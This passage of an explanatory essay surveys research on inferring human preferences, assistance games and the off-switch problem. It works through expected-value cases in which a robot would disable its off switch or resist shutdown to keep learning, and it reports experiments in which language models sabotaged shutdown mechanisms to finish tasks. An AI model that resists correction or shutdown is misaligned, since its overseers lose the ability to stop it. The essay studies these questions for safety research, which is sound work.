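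If she picks B, a program that assumes she judges only what the clip shows must explain her choice by something in it. It may conclude that she values moving towards the goal for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy make the same point about chess. A judge who wants only to win will often prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen. The program should learn that she wants to win and expects capturing queens to help. If it learned instead that she likes capturing queens, it might go after them even when doing so would lose the game.

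Another score is regret, which measures how far the moves in a clip fall short of the best possible play. Clip A has a regret of 4 and clip B a regret of 0, so B does better on this score too. But the score relies on the judge being right about how the game works. Suppose she believes that a vehicle leaving the left edge of the map reappears on the right, so that clip A ends one move from the goal. She will expect a total of −1 + 49 = 48 from A and pick it. A program given the real map, and built on the assumption that she knows it too, will infer that she finds something rewarding at the left edge.

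Marklund and Van Roy's solution is to treat her expectations as a second unknown. They score a clip by what they call its bootstrapped return:

S = the rewards inside the clip + V(the situation in which it ends),

where V is the reward that the judge expects from then on, rightly or wrongly. The program learns V along with the rewards, so it can attribute her choice to a false belief about the map and still learn that she wants the vehicle to reach the goal.

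They also prove a theorem that connects clips with complete futures. It assumes that a reward function can represent the person's preferences between lotteries over endless futures, and that she ranks clips as she would rank the futures she imagines would follow them. Then some combination of rewards and expectations fits all her choices between clips, and the rewards in any combination that fits will rank the lotteries as she does. Under the same scoring rule, the program recovers suitable rewards even from a judge who considers only what happens in the clips, whereas the simpler rule can go wrong if the judge also considers what would happen afterwards.

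This would be very useful to Russell, since a machine could learn someone's preferences between complete futures without showing her any. But the theorem requires her to imagine a world in which the effects of any clip eventually fade, so that the long-run share of time spent in each situation is the same wherever the clip ends. That may suit a warehouse robot, but it doesn't suit a choice about whether to have a child or one in which somebody might die. The theorem also separates goals from false beliefs but not from every kind of error, because it assumes that she compares clips correctly given what she believes. People who choose one bet but put a higher price on the other don't always do that. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is another normative assumption, though a less strict one than most.

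### Teaching the judges

Designers can also leave the scoring rule alone and try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They taught volunteers how the game awards points, then asked them to compare pairs of clips. Some volunteers had help that steered them towards judging by the points inside the clip, some had help that steered them towards judging by regret, and a control group had neither. The researchers then checked whether the answers fitted the intended rule better than the control group's answers did:

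| Intervention | People per group | Towards points inside the clip | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's score on the screen | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teaching people to work out the score | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Small shift | No significant shift |

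The clear shifts were significant at the 1% level and the small one at the 5% level. Showing the scores wouldn't work in practice, because a designer who could calculate them wouldn't need the volunteers. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out, although the control group in that experiment was already fairly close to the regret rule.

Changing the question is the most practical of these methods, since it only requires different wording. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw a question about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, neither new question produced a significant shift towards its intended rule. The one that asked which path people would prefer to start with shifted them significantly towards regret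 instead.

In most of the experiments, the program learned a better reward function from answers that fitted the rule better, as measured by how often a vehicle trained on that function played nearly perfectly. The main exception was the group that learned to add up the points inside a clip. Their answers followed the rule closely, but the program learned less from them than from the control group's answers. So it isn't enough for judges to follow the assumed rule if the rule leaves out information the program needs.

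These were small groups playing a toy game, and the researchers could check the result because they had told everyone how many points each thing was worth. Clara has no list of points when she compares two lives, so there would be no way to tell whether training had helped her express her preferences or had given her new ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change only how people express their preferences, which is plausible in the game. They also report earlier findings that people who label data sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will shape an AI system.

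The wording of a question can also change whether it is about an outcome or a decision. A winning lottery ticket is a better outcome than a losing one, but buying a ticket may be a poor decision either way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that designers could ask both kinds of question and combine the answers, which would give a program more information than either kind alone.

So far, these scoring rules matter more for robots than for chatbots. Most chatbot training compares single answers, and the rules differ little when there is only one step to judge. But the judge still has to guess what would happen if someone acted on each answer, because two pieces of medical advice can read equally well even though only one of them may work.

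### Predicting what one person will choose

A program can also predict what people will choose without inferring their rewards. Language models have become good at this for people in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. When tested on people whose data it had not seen, Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. In these tests, it could use the choices a person had already made in the same experiment, and most of the tasks were simple, such as choosing between gambles.

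Predicting how one person will differ from others is much harder. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave language models extensive information about particular Americans and had the models answer for them in 19 new studies. Across 164 measures, the correlation between the models' answers and the people's own averaged about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The detailed information helped predict how people differed from one another, but hardly improved predictions of anyone's exact answers.

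The 2026 studies of the PRISM chatbot ratings support the same conclusion, since information about the individual rater improved predictions only slightly. Part of the difficulty must be that people don't always give the same answer twice, so even an ideal model would not be perfectly accurate. More data about each person would probably help.

These are predictions about gambles, survey questions and chatbot answers. Nobody has tested predictions about choices between complete futures, because nobody has made such a choice. Better prediction would not remove Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because they assumed that the machine could already predict everything a person does. A perfect model of Harriet would predict that she chooses the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot, and its designers would still have to decide which of the two answers to treat as her preference.

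## Acting for a person whose preferences are partly unknown

If a machine can't learn all of a person's preferences, it has to act without knowing some of them. Russell thinks it can do this safely as long as it takes its own ignorance into account. In *Human Compatible*, he proposes three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At first, the machine doesn't know for certain what those preferences are.
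3. What people do is its ultimate source of information about their preferences.

The first principle gives the machine no goals of its own, not even survival. The second distinguishes it from a machine with a fixed objective, which has nothing left to learn about what it should do.

### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical version of these principles. In the simplest case, the players are Harriet and a robot, and both try to maximise Harriet's reward. She knows her reward function, but the robot doesn't. The robot starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each reward function she might have, and revises these probabilities as it watches and talks to her. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues introduced such games in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

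Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that Harriet acts as if she were alone. In an assistance game, she knows the robot is there, so she can teach it. She might open her bedroom window on an evening when she doesn't need the air, just to show the robot she likes it open at night. A robot that understands why she did this can learn more from it.

Russell points out that the robot's uncertainty changes its behaviour only if it can find out more. Suppose Harriet is equally likely to value a plant in her kitchen at 6 or at −2. If the robot could never find out which, it might as well treat the plant as worth the average, 2, and buy it. But if it can ask first and buy the plant only if she would like it, the expected value rises to 0.5 × 6 = 3.

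### The off switch

A robot with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether making the robot uncertain about human preferences would remove this reason.

Suppose Harriet's robot is thinking of cutting down a tree that darkens her kitchen. It believes there is a 70% chance that she would be glad of the light, which would make the action worth 10 to her. There is a 30% chance that she would be miserable without the tree, which would make it worth −20. The robot can disable its off switch and cut the tree down, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. If she always decides correctly, the values are:

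| Robot's choice | If she would be glad | If she would be miserable | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let her decide | 10 | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

Letting her decide beats acting at once by 6, the expected loss that her veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a person who always decides correctly is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The same reasoning shows that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

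Harriet will sometimes be wrong, though. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the tree should go or stay. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e.

This is more than 1 only if e is below 6/13, or about 46%. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 0.5, because the robot would learn nothing about the tree from her decision.

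People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this with the kind of noisy choice rule used in inverse reinforcement learning. Harriet lets the robot go ahead with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where U is what the action is worth to her and β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 10, she wrongly saves the tree 27% of the time but wrongly gives it up only 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 4.4.

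The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate from Harriet. If it were 99% sure that she would be glad, acting at once would be worth 9.7 and deferring would be worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it would defer only if she erred less than 2% of the time. If it were certain, any chance of error would be enough for it to ignore her. Ignoring a person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

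A robot needs some idea of what Harriet wants to know which plans are worth proposing, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

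### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the tree only from Harriet's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources of information, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. On this basis, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, objects that once the robot has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. The institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

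If the robot has learned Harriet's preferences correctly, this may do her no harm. But suppose its designers gave zero probability to anyone loving a tree. Learning from evidence means multiplying each prior probability by how well that possibility fits the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. When Harriet shouts at the robot to stop, it has to find another explanation, such as that she is confused, and so it treats her protests as evidence of her mistakes rather than its own.

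Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with a superintelligent machine that has absurd ideas about what people want. Suppose it is sure that they want the universe filled with either red paperclips or yellow staples, and thinks each equally likely. Getting the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If people would achieve a value of c by running things themselves, the machine's options look like this:

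| Option | Expected value, as the machine sees it |
|---|---|
| Guess now | 0.5 |
| Let people switch it off | c |
| Refuse, find out which they want, then make it | Almost 1 |

Without the last option, the machine would accept being switched off whenever c was above 0.5. When that option is available, the machine will resist unless people would do almost as well without it. Because the machine can foresee this, it has a reason to resist even while it is still uncertain.

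Russell replied that such a machine would have to start with a prior that ruled out everything except paperclips and staples, and that nobody should build one like that. Yudkowsky answered that any rule people now know how to write down would lead a machine to values far from human ones. He added that the machine would stop deferring once it no longer expected to find evidence worth the effort of looking, even if it was still uncertain.

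Russell also argued that continuing to observe people is itself an action, so a machine should announce it and let them object, unless it is certain that they will allow it or that observing is harmless. This is a good reply if the machine treats objections as evidence about what people want, but it doesn't help much if the machine's prior makes it dismiss valid objections as mistakes.

Russell and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much progress it is to have a machine look for human preferences. Russell compared this to writing a program that finds square roots, which is far easier than working out the square root of a trillion-digit number in one's head. Yudkowsky agreed that the approach could be progress towards a machine with the right goals, but denied that it makes a machine with the wrong goals any easier to switch off.

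Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement is about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. This seems right, and the off-switch theorem can't settle it, because the theorem assumes that the robot understands how Harriet's decisions relate to her preferences. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which programmers' errors in the possible reward functions remove the machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey suggests looking for machines whose obedience depends on less of the system being correct, such as one small module that engineers have verified. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that a robot in an assistance game will respond properly to shutdown requests. Two of them are that the person never asks for shutdown needlessly and that the robot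 knows everything she has observed. But people often want an off switch because they may notice something the robot has missed.

Uncertainty therefore gives a machine a reason to defer to people while it is learning, but doesn't protect them from a badly chosen prior. Russell's last reply was that small errors needn't matter, because people who got 99.9% of the utility they could have had would probably still do far better than on their own.

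### When an objective leaves something out

An objective can describe what people want almost correctly and still lead to an outcome worth much less than 99.9% of the best one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that are correct about the things they include but omit some of the things people value.

In their example, a company that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise those two. Suppose that it starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no number can fall below zero:

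| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| When it has used up the spare attention | 5 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| When it can do no better on its objective | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |

At first, the system improves things by using spare attention. Later, it can increase revenue and engagement only by reducing diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell below its starting level, no matter which two attributes the designers chose.

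They proved that if this process settles down, everything the designers left out will be at its lowest possible level, because it has no weight in the objective. In this example, the damage is limited because diversity can't fall below zero. Their main theorem concerns when it can be unlimited. It makes these assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute.
- The attributes compete for limited resources.
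- The robot's objective leaves out at least one attribute and always favours more of the others.
- The robot pursues this objective to its limit, and nobody stops it or changes the objective.

Given these assumptions, every incomplete objective can push utility below any given level, provided that the omitted attributes can fall far enough, if and only if no level of utility can be maintained while some attribute rises or falls without limit.

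To illustrate this condition, suppose a robot runs a factory and its objective leaves out the river. Each change it makes reduces the clean water by one unit. The first change adds 8 units of output, and each later change adds half as much as the one before. After 100 changes, people have lost 100 units of clean water for less than 16 units of output. If every change added a full unit of output instead, and people valued a unit of output as much as a unit of clean water, they would never be worse off.

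In reality, losses have limits, since a river can only get so dirty and harm to a person's health can't go beyond death. But the losses may still be severe enough that these limits matter little. More importantly, the theorem describes what happens in the end. As the recommendation example shows, an incomplete objective can be useful for a while if someone stops the machine in time.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to let the objective refer to everything in the world, including things nobody has listed as valuable, so that a machine can avoid changing them. With a large enough penalty for changing diversity or well-being, the recommendation system would leave both alone. The other remedy is for people to revise the objective regularly as they see what is happening. If diversity collapsed, the company could add it to the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove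 that in their model regular revision leaves people better off even if the machine behaves as badly as its current objective allows. But the machine must accept the revisions, and a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist them.

Small errors can also do serious harm when the designers leave nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how this can happen when an objective gives a small reward for something that is useful only as a step towards a goal. Suppose a machine earns 100 for completing a task and then has to wait about 1,000 steps before it can start again, so it earns about 0.1 per step on average. If the designers mistakenly add a reward of 5 for being one stage short of completion, the machine can earn 5 at every step by staying there, so it will never complete the task.

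### What an unbroken vase reveals

Penalising all changes is a crude way to protect things that nobody has mentioned, because people want some changes. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a robot can learn which changes to avoid from the state of its surroundings. People have usually been acting in a place before the robot arrives, so its state already reflects what they want.

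In one simulated room, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door. The direct route passes through a vase, and she forgets to tell the robot not to break it. But the robot can see that the vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room. For each preference she might have, it estimates how likely she would have been to leave the room in this state.

Suppose it starts with even odds that she cares about the vase. If she cares, she will certainly have left it intact, and if she doesn't, she would have broken it half the time. The chance that she cares is then

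(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

In the simulation, the robot learned to give broken vases a negative reward and walked around the vase. A carpet gives the robot much less evidence, because the carpet would look the same whether or not Alice liked walking on it.

Doing nothing is often a good default because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. A robot can have a reason to leave Harriet's tree alone before it knows anything about her feelings for it, because the tree has been there for thirty years and she could have had it cut down at any time.

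But the robot needn't leave everything alone. In another simulation, it saw apples in a basket near some apple trees, concluded that Alice wanted apples, and picked more. Robots using two methods that simply penalised changes picked none. Russell expects a robot in an assistance game to interfere as little as possible with things whose value it doesn't know. He adds that even a robot that knew nothing about people's preferences would take actions that gave them more options.

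The method can fail when Alice has never had a chance to break the vase. Shah and colleagues tested this by putting the vase on the robot's route but far from Alice's. Her behaviour then gave no evidence about the vase, and the robot broke it. With the methods that penalised changes, the robot left it intact.

The state of the world also reflects what people were able to do. Harriet's tree may still be standing because she couldn't afford to remove it, and a swamp full of mosquitoes doesn't show that the villagers want malaria. To infer preferences from the state of the world, a robot needs to know how the world works and what people could have changed. Shah and colleagues gave their program this knowledge, along with a list of features to consider. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, provided less of this information and instead trained models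 to work backwards from a state to the actions that probably produced it. From a single state, their program could reproduce a particular skill in a simulated robot.

### Giving shutdown strict priority

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue that a safe assistant needs more than uncertainty. They treat the off-switch problem as a signalling game, in which one player sends the other messages about private information. Harriet's messages are her preferences between options. The robot uses them to estimate her utilities, then acts, does nothing or defers to her. An earlier paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), also allowed for irrational people but, according to Benavoli and colleagues, represented them as always choosing what was worst for them.

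Their first result, published earlier in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), is close to that of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. If Harriet is fully rational, the robot always remains under her supervision. If her rationality is limited, it does so only if it represents its uncertainty about her utilities. A program that produces a single best estimate of those utilities, as many neural networks do, doesn't meet this condition. Representing uncertainty may not be enough, since even an uncertain robot will stop deferring to someone who makes too many mistakes.

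The second result concerns incomparable options. When people compare chatbot answers for training, they usually have to pick one. Clara, who finds accounting and skydiving incomparable, might pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot that assumes complete preferences will interpret such changes as mistakes. If the robot then assumed that she was wrong half the time about everything, her error rate would exceed the 46% limit in the tree example, and it would stop letting her decide. They propose letting people say that they can't choose and giving the robot a model that can represent this.

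Their third result concerns the shutdown problem, which in Thornley's version is to design a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise works competently. He proved, under standard assumptions about decision-making, that a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed, and will then try to influence it. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

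Benavoli and colleagues first make the value of shutting down depend on what Harriet has said, since she wants the robot to shut down only when she tells it to. But a finite value for obeying isn't enough. If obeying is worth 1,000 and finishing the task is worth 1,500, the robot will finish the task instead of obeying. Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, which means enough of a small good always outweighs a large one. They propose non-Archimedean utilities, in which some differences are infinitely larger than others.

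They represent these with lexicographic utilities, which work like alphabetical order. Each action gets a list of numbers, and the robot compares the second numbers only if the first are equal. If obedience comes first and the task second, shutting down scores (1, 0) and finishing the task scores (0, 1,500). Shutting down wins, and would still win if the task were worth a billion. When Harriet hasn't asked for shutdown, all the acceptable actions tie on obedience, so the robot can choose between them by how well they do the task.

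Such a utility violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, because no risk of disobeying, however small, is worth taking for the sake of the task. Suppose the robot could reduce its chance of missing a shutdown request from one in a billion to one in two billion by listening to Harriet all day and doing no work. If it maximised its expected scores in order of priority, it would do so. Designers would have to prevent this, perhaps by treating risks below some level as equal, but then they would need to choose the level.

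Researchers also disagree about what shutdown behaviour people should want. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits the requirement to particular circumstances and drops the rule against causing shutdown requests. If a machine's actions would lead to a catastrophe, it may be good for the machine to encourage people to switch it off.

### Solving larger assistance games

Even a well-designed assistance game is of little use if a machine can't work out what to do in it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes most earlier experiments as small, with about ten or fewer possible reward settings and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. It extends the approach to a setting like the building game Minecraft, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. That is far too many to consider one at a time, so it is good evidence that assistance games needn't stay small. But the model still includes the person's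 goal, so the experiment doesn't test what an assistant would do if its designers had left that goal out.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly and each learn how to act. It gives efficient algorithms that guarantee, in the long run, a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best achievable result. Assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every such game. This limit applies to the hardest games, and an assistant may do much better in ordinary ones.

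In the best strategies for many assistance games, the person chooses actions partly to teach the robot, and the robot interprets them with this in mind. Calculating these strategies exactly usually takes too long for a robot that has to respond at once. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows how a robot can do so while it is running if a single step is enough to resolve its uncertainty. Harriet's tree could be such a case, since one clear answer from her might be all the robot needs.

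## How much understanding is needed to avoid catastrophe

Clara can't choose between her life as an accountant and her life as a skydiving instructor. Suppose she then watches a third film, in which everyone on Earth dies next spring, and a fourth, in which machines rule humanity forever and nobody can remove them. She would easily rank both below either career. She would probably give the same answer if she had slept badly, watched the films in a different order, or been asked to price them instead of picking one. Ann and Ben, who disagreed about a slice of cake, would presumably agree with her ranking.

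Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent machines built with anything like current methods would kill us all. In an online supplement to the book, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they observe that most people don't want a machine to kill them or their families, but that some leading AI researchers and executives are more open to a smarter species replacing humanity.

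Avoiding the futures that nearly everyone ranks last takes much less knowledge than finding the best one. Suppose Harriet gives extinction a utility of 0, the best ordinary future a utility of 1, and every other ordinary future at least 0.9. A plan that is sure to lead to an ordinary future is worth at least 0.9 to her, even if the machine picks the one she likes least. A plan with an 80% chance of the best future and a 20% chance of extinction is worth 0.8. The machine can reject the second plan without knowing how she ranks ordinary futures, such as whether she would rather learn Italian or live by the sea.

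This depends on the 0.9, though. If Harriet valued some ordinary futures at only 0.5, the risky plan might be better for her. So people who all put extinction last can still disagree about how much risk of it to accept, for example to get a cure for cancer ten years sooner. They can also disagree about which futures belong in the bottom group. A machine that governed kindly, and let people overrule it on most matters but not all, might look like subjugation to Ann and good government to Ben. And if a superintelligent machine has options that nobody has thought of, as Conitzer expects, people may not recognise every catastrophe from a description.

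### Getting the dilemmas wrong

Russell relies on this kind of coarse agreement when he says that machines could resolve most moral dilemmas wrongly without catastrophe for humanity. In a passage from *Human Compatible* that Gardels quotes, he points out that a dilemma has good arguments on both sides, and that the survival of the human race "is not a moral dilemma". Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients, a woman of thirty with poor chances and a man of sixty with better ones. Whatever the machine decides, someone who could have lived may die. That is terrible for one family, but a hospital that always made what you consider the wrong choice would still function, and people could change its policy next year.

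In the same passage, Russell says that getting people's values wrong when putting them into a machine is "potentially catastrophic". The two claims are compatible if the errors are of different kinds. The hospital's machine is wrong about a case on which people disagree, but it matches their preferences on nearly everything else. A machine with a fixed objective that omits clean air is wrong about something everyone wants, and it has no reason to change course when people complain.

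Russell's claim covers most dilemmas, but not all. A wrong answer to whether we should maximise total or average happiness does no harm in a seminar today, but it could do enormous harm if a machine that controlled how many people would exist acted on it. Most dilemmas have low stakes because the person or machine deciding them has limited power and someone can reverse the decision.

### Two strawberries and the orbit of the Earth

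Yudkowsky once proposed a test in which a powerful machine must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. The task is beyond current human technology but has almost nothing to do with ethics. Some researchers therefore hope to solve the general problem of getting a powerful machine to do a limited job safely, and add human values later.

Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on inferring preferences, thinks this is the wrong order. A powerful machine affects the world whatever it does. It may buy equipment or release tiny robots to gather materials, and people will react to its existence. The designers don't want these effects to be large or dangerous, but Armstrong argues that which effects count as large or dangerous, in the sense they intend, depends on what people care about.

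Armstrong imagines that the machine's work has shifted the Earth's balance very slightly, so that in a billion years the planets will be in noticeably different places. We wouldn't mind this at all, but measured by the mass displaced, it is a far bigger effect than the death of every human being. A machine that minimised its physical impact might therefore kill everybody if that helped it put the planets back. We also don't much mind if a late train leads different couples to meet and different children to be born, but we would mind a great deal if an important invention never happened. Even after copying the strawberries, the machine must decide which people, if any, may use its tiny robots. Armstrong concludes that it can't make such trade-offs safely unless it has most of human values.

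The example of the planets shows that no purely physical measure of impact will work, but not how much the machine must know about human values. Recognising that an effect is neutral may be easier than working out whether it is an improvement, as one reader objected to Armstrong. Even if you don't know how your neighbours would like their street to look, you can tell that they won't care which of two identical bricks you use.

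However, a machine with greater foresight needs more understanding. Suppose a machine is meant to make an apple fall off a table, and predicts that running a fan for a few minutes would do it. If it can also predict that the disturbed air will send a hurricane towards a city next month, it can no longer treat the weather as chance. People leave the weather to chance because they can't control it. Armstrong partly accepts this, but says people would still be indifferent if next year's weather were much the same and only arrived six days later.

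### An assistant that stops when in doubt

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agrees with Armstrong that nobody should want a machine whose motives have no connection with human values, but he denies that the machine needs all of those values. He compares two instructions that Alice might give a personal assistant. The first is to help her as much as possible while being very sure to avoid anything she would find catastrophically bad, and to do nothing when in doubt. The second is to turn her preferences into a utility function and maximize it in every situation, however bizarre. A decent assistant could follow the first by watching Alice and asking questions. Following the second is extremely hard, and one misunderstanding could ruin everything.

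To see what the first instruction demands, suppose a town asks such an assistant to get rid of the mosquitoes around its lake:

| Plan | What the assistant can tell | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Drain the lake | Almost everyone would object | Rejects the plan |
| Spray insecticide | It may kill bees, and people disagree about the risk | Asks |
| Release sterile male mosquitoes | It might work well, but nobody in the town has seen it done | Asks |
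| Offer window screens to anyone who wants them | People do this all the time and nobody seems to mind | Goes ahead |

The assistant can reduce the town's bites and keep the lake without knowing whether the residents care more about fishing or about the view. It has to recognise plans that are plainly acceptable, and to notice when it isn't sure.

Armstrong answers that an assistant able to sort plans like this would already contain nearly all of human values. Byrnes thinks this confuses the work of learning what people value with the work of designing a machine's motivation. A machine could learn what people generally find uncontroversial by watching a great many YouTube videos. More complicated customs would take more videos, but motivating the machine to follow them would be no harder for its designers. Getting it to share all of Alice's own preferences, including her oddities, would require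 much more work on its motivation.

Whether doing nothing is safe depends on the job. If the mosquitoes start to carry malaria, people may die each week that the machine waits. Byrnes would therefore keep such a machine away from jobs where inaction is dangerous, such as driving a car or running an electricity grid, at least until people had built something better with its help. He also notes that an assistant might word its questions to steer people toward certain answers. He suggests that it send people raw data about its plan and reasoning instead of writing questions. This assumes that people have tools good enough to make sense of the data.

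The definition of doubt matters too. Byrnes suggests, as an example, that an acceptable plan should have less than a 1% resemblance to "causing destruction". If that figure were a probability, it would be far too lax for a machine that takes many actions. An assistant that took 1,000 actions a year, each with an independent 0.5% chance of doing serious harm, would have less than a 1% chance of doing none that year. A machine needs more certainty about each action when it takes more actions or when its accidents could be worse.

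### What a good personal assistant would do

Rohin Shah, who has also worked on learning preferences from the state of the world, thinks Armstrong has proved something true but weak, since any safe superintelligent machine will of course contain some information about human values. Shah says even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contained a great deal, possibly more than he does himself. He thinks the machine should do whatever a well-meaning human assistant would do in its position, which doesn't require answering every strange question in philosophy.

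Armstrong challenges this approach with a harder case, in which a machine knows that its actions will lead people to adopt one of two new AI designs, and that either would put the world in an unfamiliar situation. Shah replies that the machine should tell the people it works for, explain truthfully what would follow from each design, and ask which they prefer. If it can predict that their answer will depend on the order of its questions, it should ask how they would like to be consulted. If that doesn't settle it, the machine can pick at random or take an average. If there is no time to ask, it can make its best guess.

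This works well in the mosquito case. Suppose the town council favours sterile mosquitoes when the assistant starts with the bees, and insecticide when it starts with the cost. The assistant can point this out and ask the councillors how they want to hear the evidence. If they still can't decide, they can toss a coin, because they consider either plan acceptable and can switch next summer. A coin toss is much harder to accept for the two AI designs, because one of them might be disastrous and people may not be able to go back. Shah's procedure therefore needs someone who can understand the question, and a choice that can either wait for an answer or be undone later. In his own example of what can go wrong without these, a machine that doesn't know whether you want to explore space or stay on Earth guesses that you want to stay, and makes it impossible for you ever to leave.

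The researcher Wei Dai challenged Shah with cases where asking a person doesn't help because they don't know what to answer. For example, someone might threaten to create and torture huge numbers of simulated people unless you hand over most of your resources. Whether you should give in depends partly on how you weigh that suffering against the good you could do with the resources, and few people have settled that question. Shah conceded that full knowledge of human values would help here.

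He still thinks such problems deserve less effort than getting machines to try to help people. He estimated that the risk of an existential catastrophe from failing to do that is about 100 times the risk from AI systems that talk people into bad values, whereas Dai put the ratio between one and five. Neither estimate is based on data, but if Dai's is closer to the truth, a machine that asks before acting could still let people ruin their own future.

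### Near misses

Yudkowsky and Soares think most machines with partly human values would still bring disaster. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to their book, they imagine a superintelligent machine that has all human values except a liking for novelty. It works out the best possible day and makes everyone relive it forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could get that close could surely stop the machine and add the missing value. They use the example to show that a machine can share nearly all our values and still produce a future we would hate. The theorem about omitted attributes supports a similar conclusion, provided nobody interrupts the machine.

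The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that machines might be at least slightly kind to us, as people are to animals. A millionth of the universe's resources would be more than enough for a pleasant life on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a small preference can go wrong in many ways. People who want to preserve nature would happily get rid of the parasites that eat other animals alive, and a machine that liked preserving humans might change us just as confidently. A machine that cared a little about "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of the world. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, which outnumber all other animals. It might hold humanity to the moral opinions of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

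These examples show that a vague concern for humans can still lead to awful results. A list of ways to fail can't show that such results are likely, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that they aren't making predictions. They consider it hopeless for designers to write down every human desire with the right weight, and they don't claim that this is necessary. In principle, a machine could have the single goal of doing what people mean, and learn the details. But they think that even this is far beyond the current practice of training huge networks whose workings nobody understands. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, they accept that someone who knew how to build such a machine could leave room for error, but they reject the inference that a machine that behaves well 95% of the time would give us 95% of a good future.

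### Recognising a cat and drawing the perfect one

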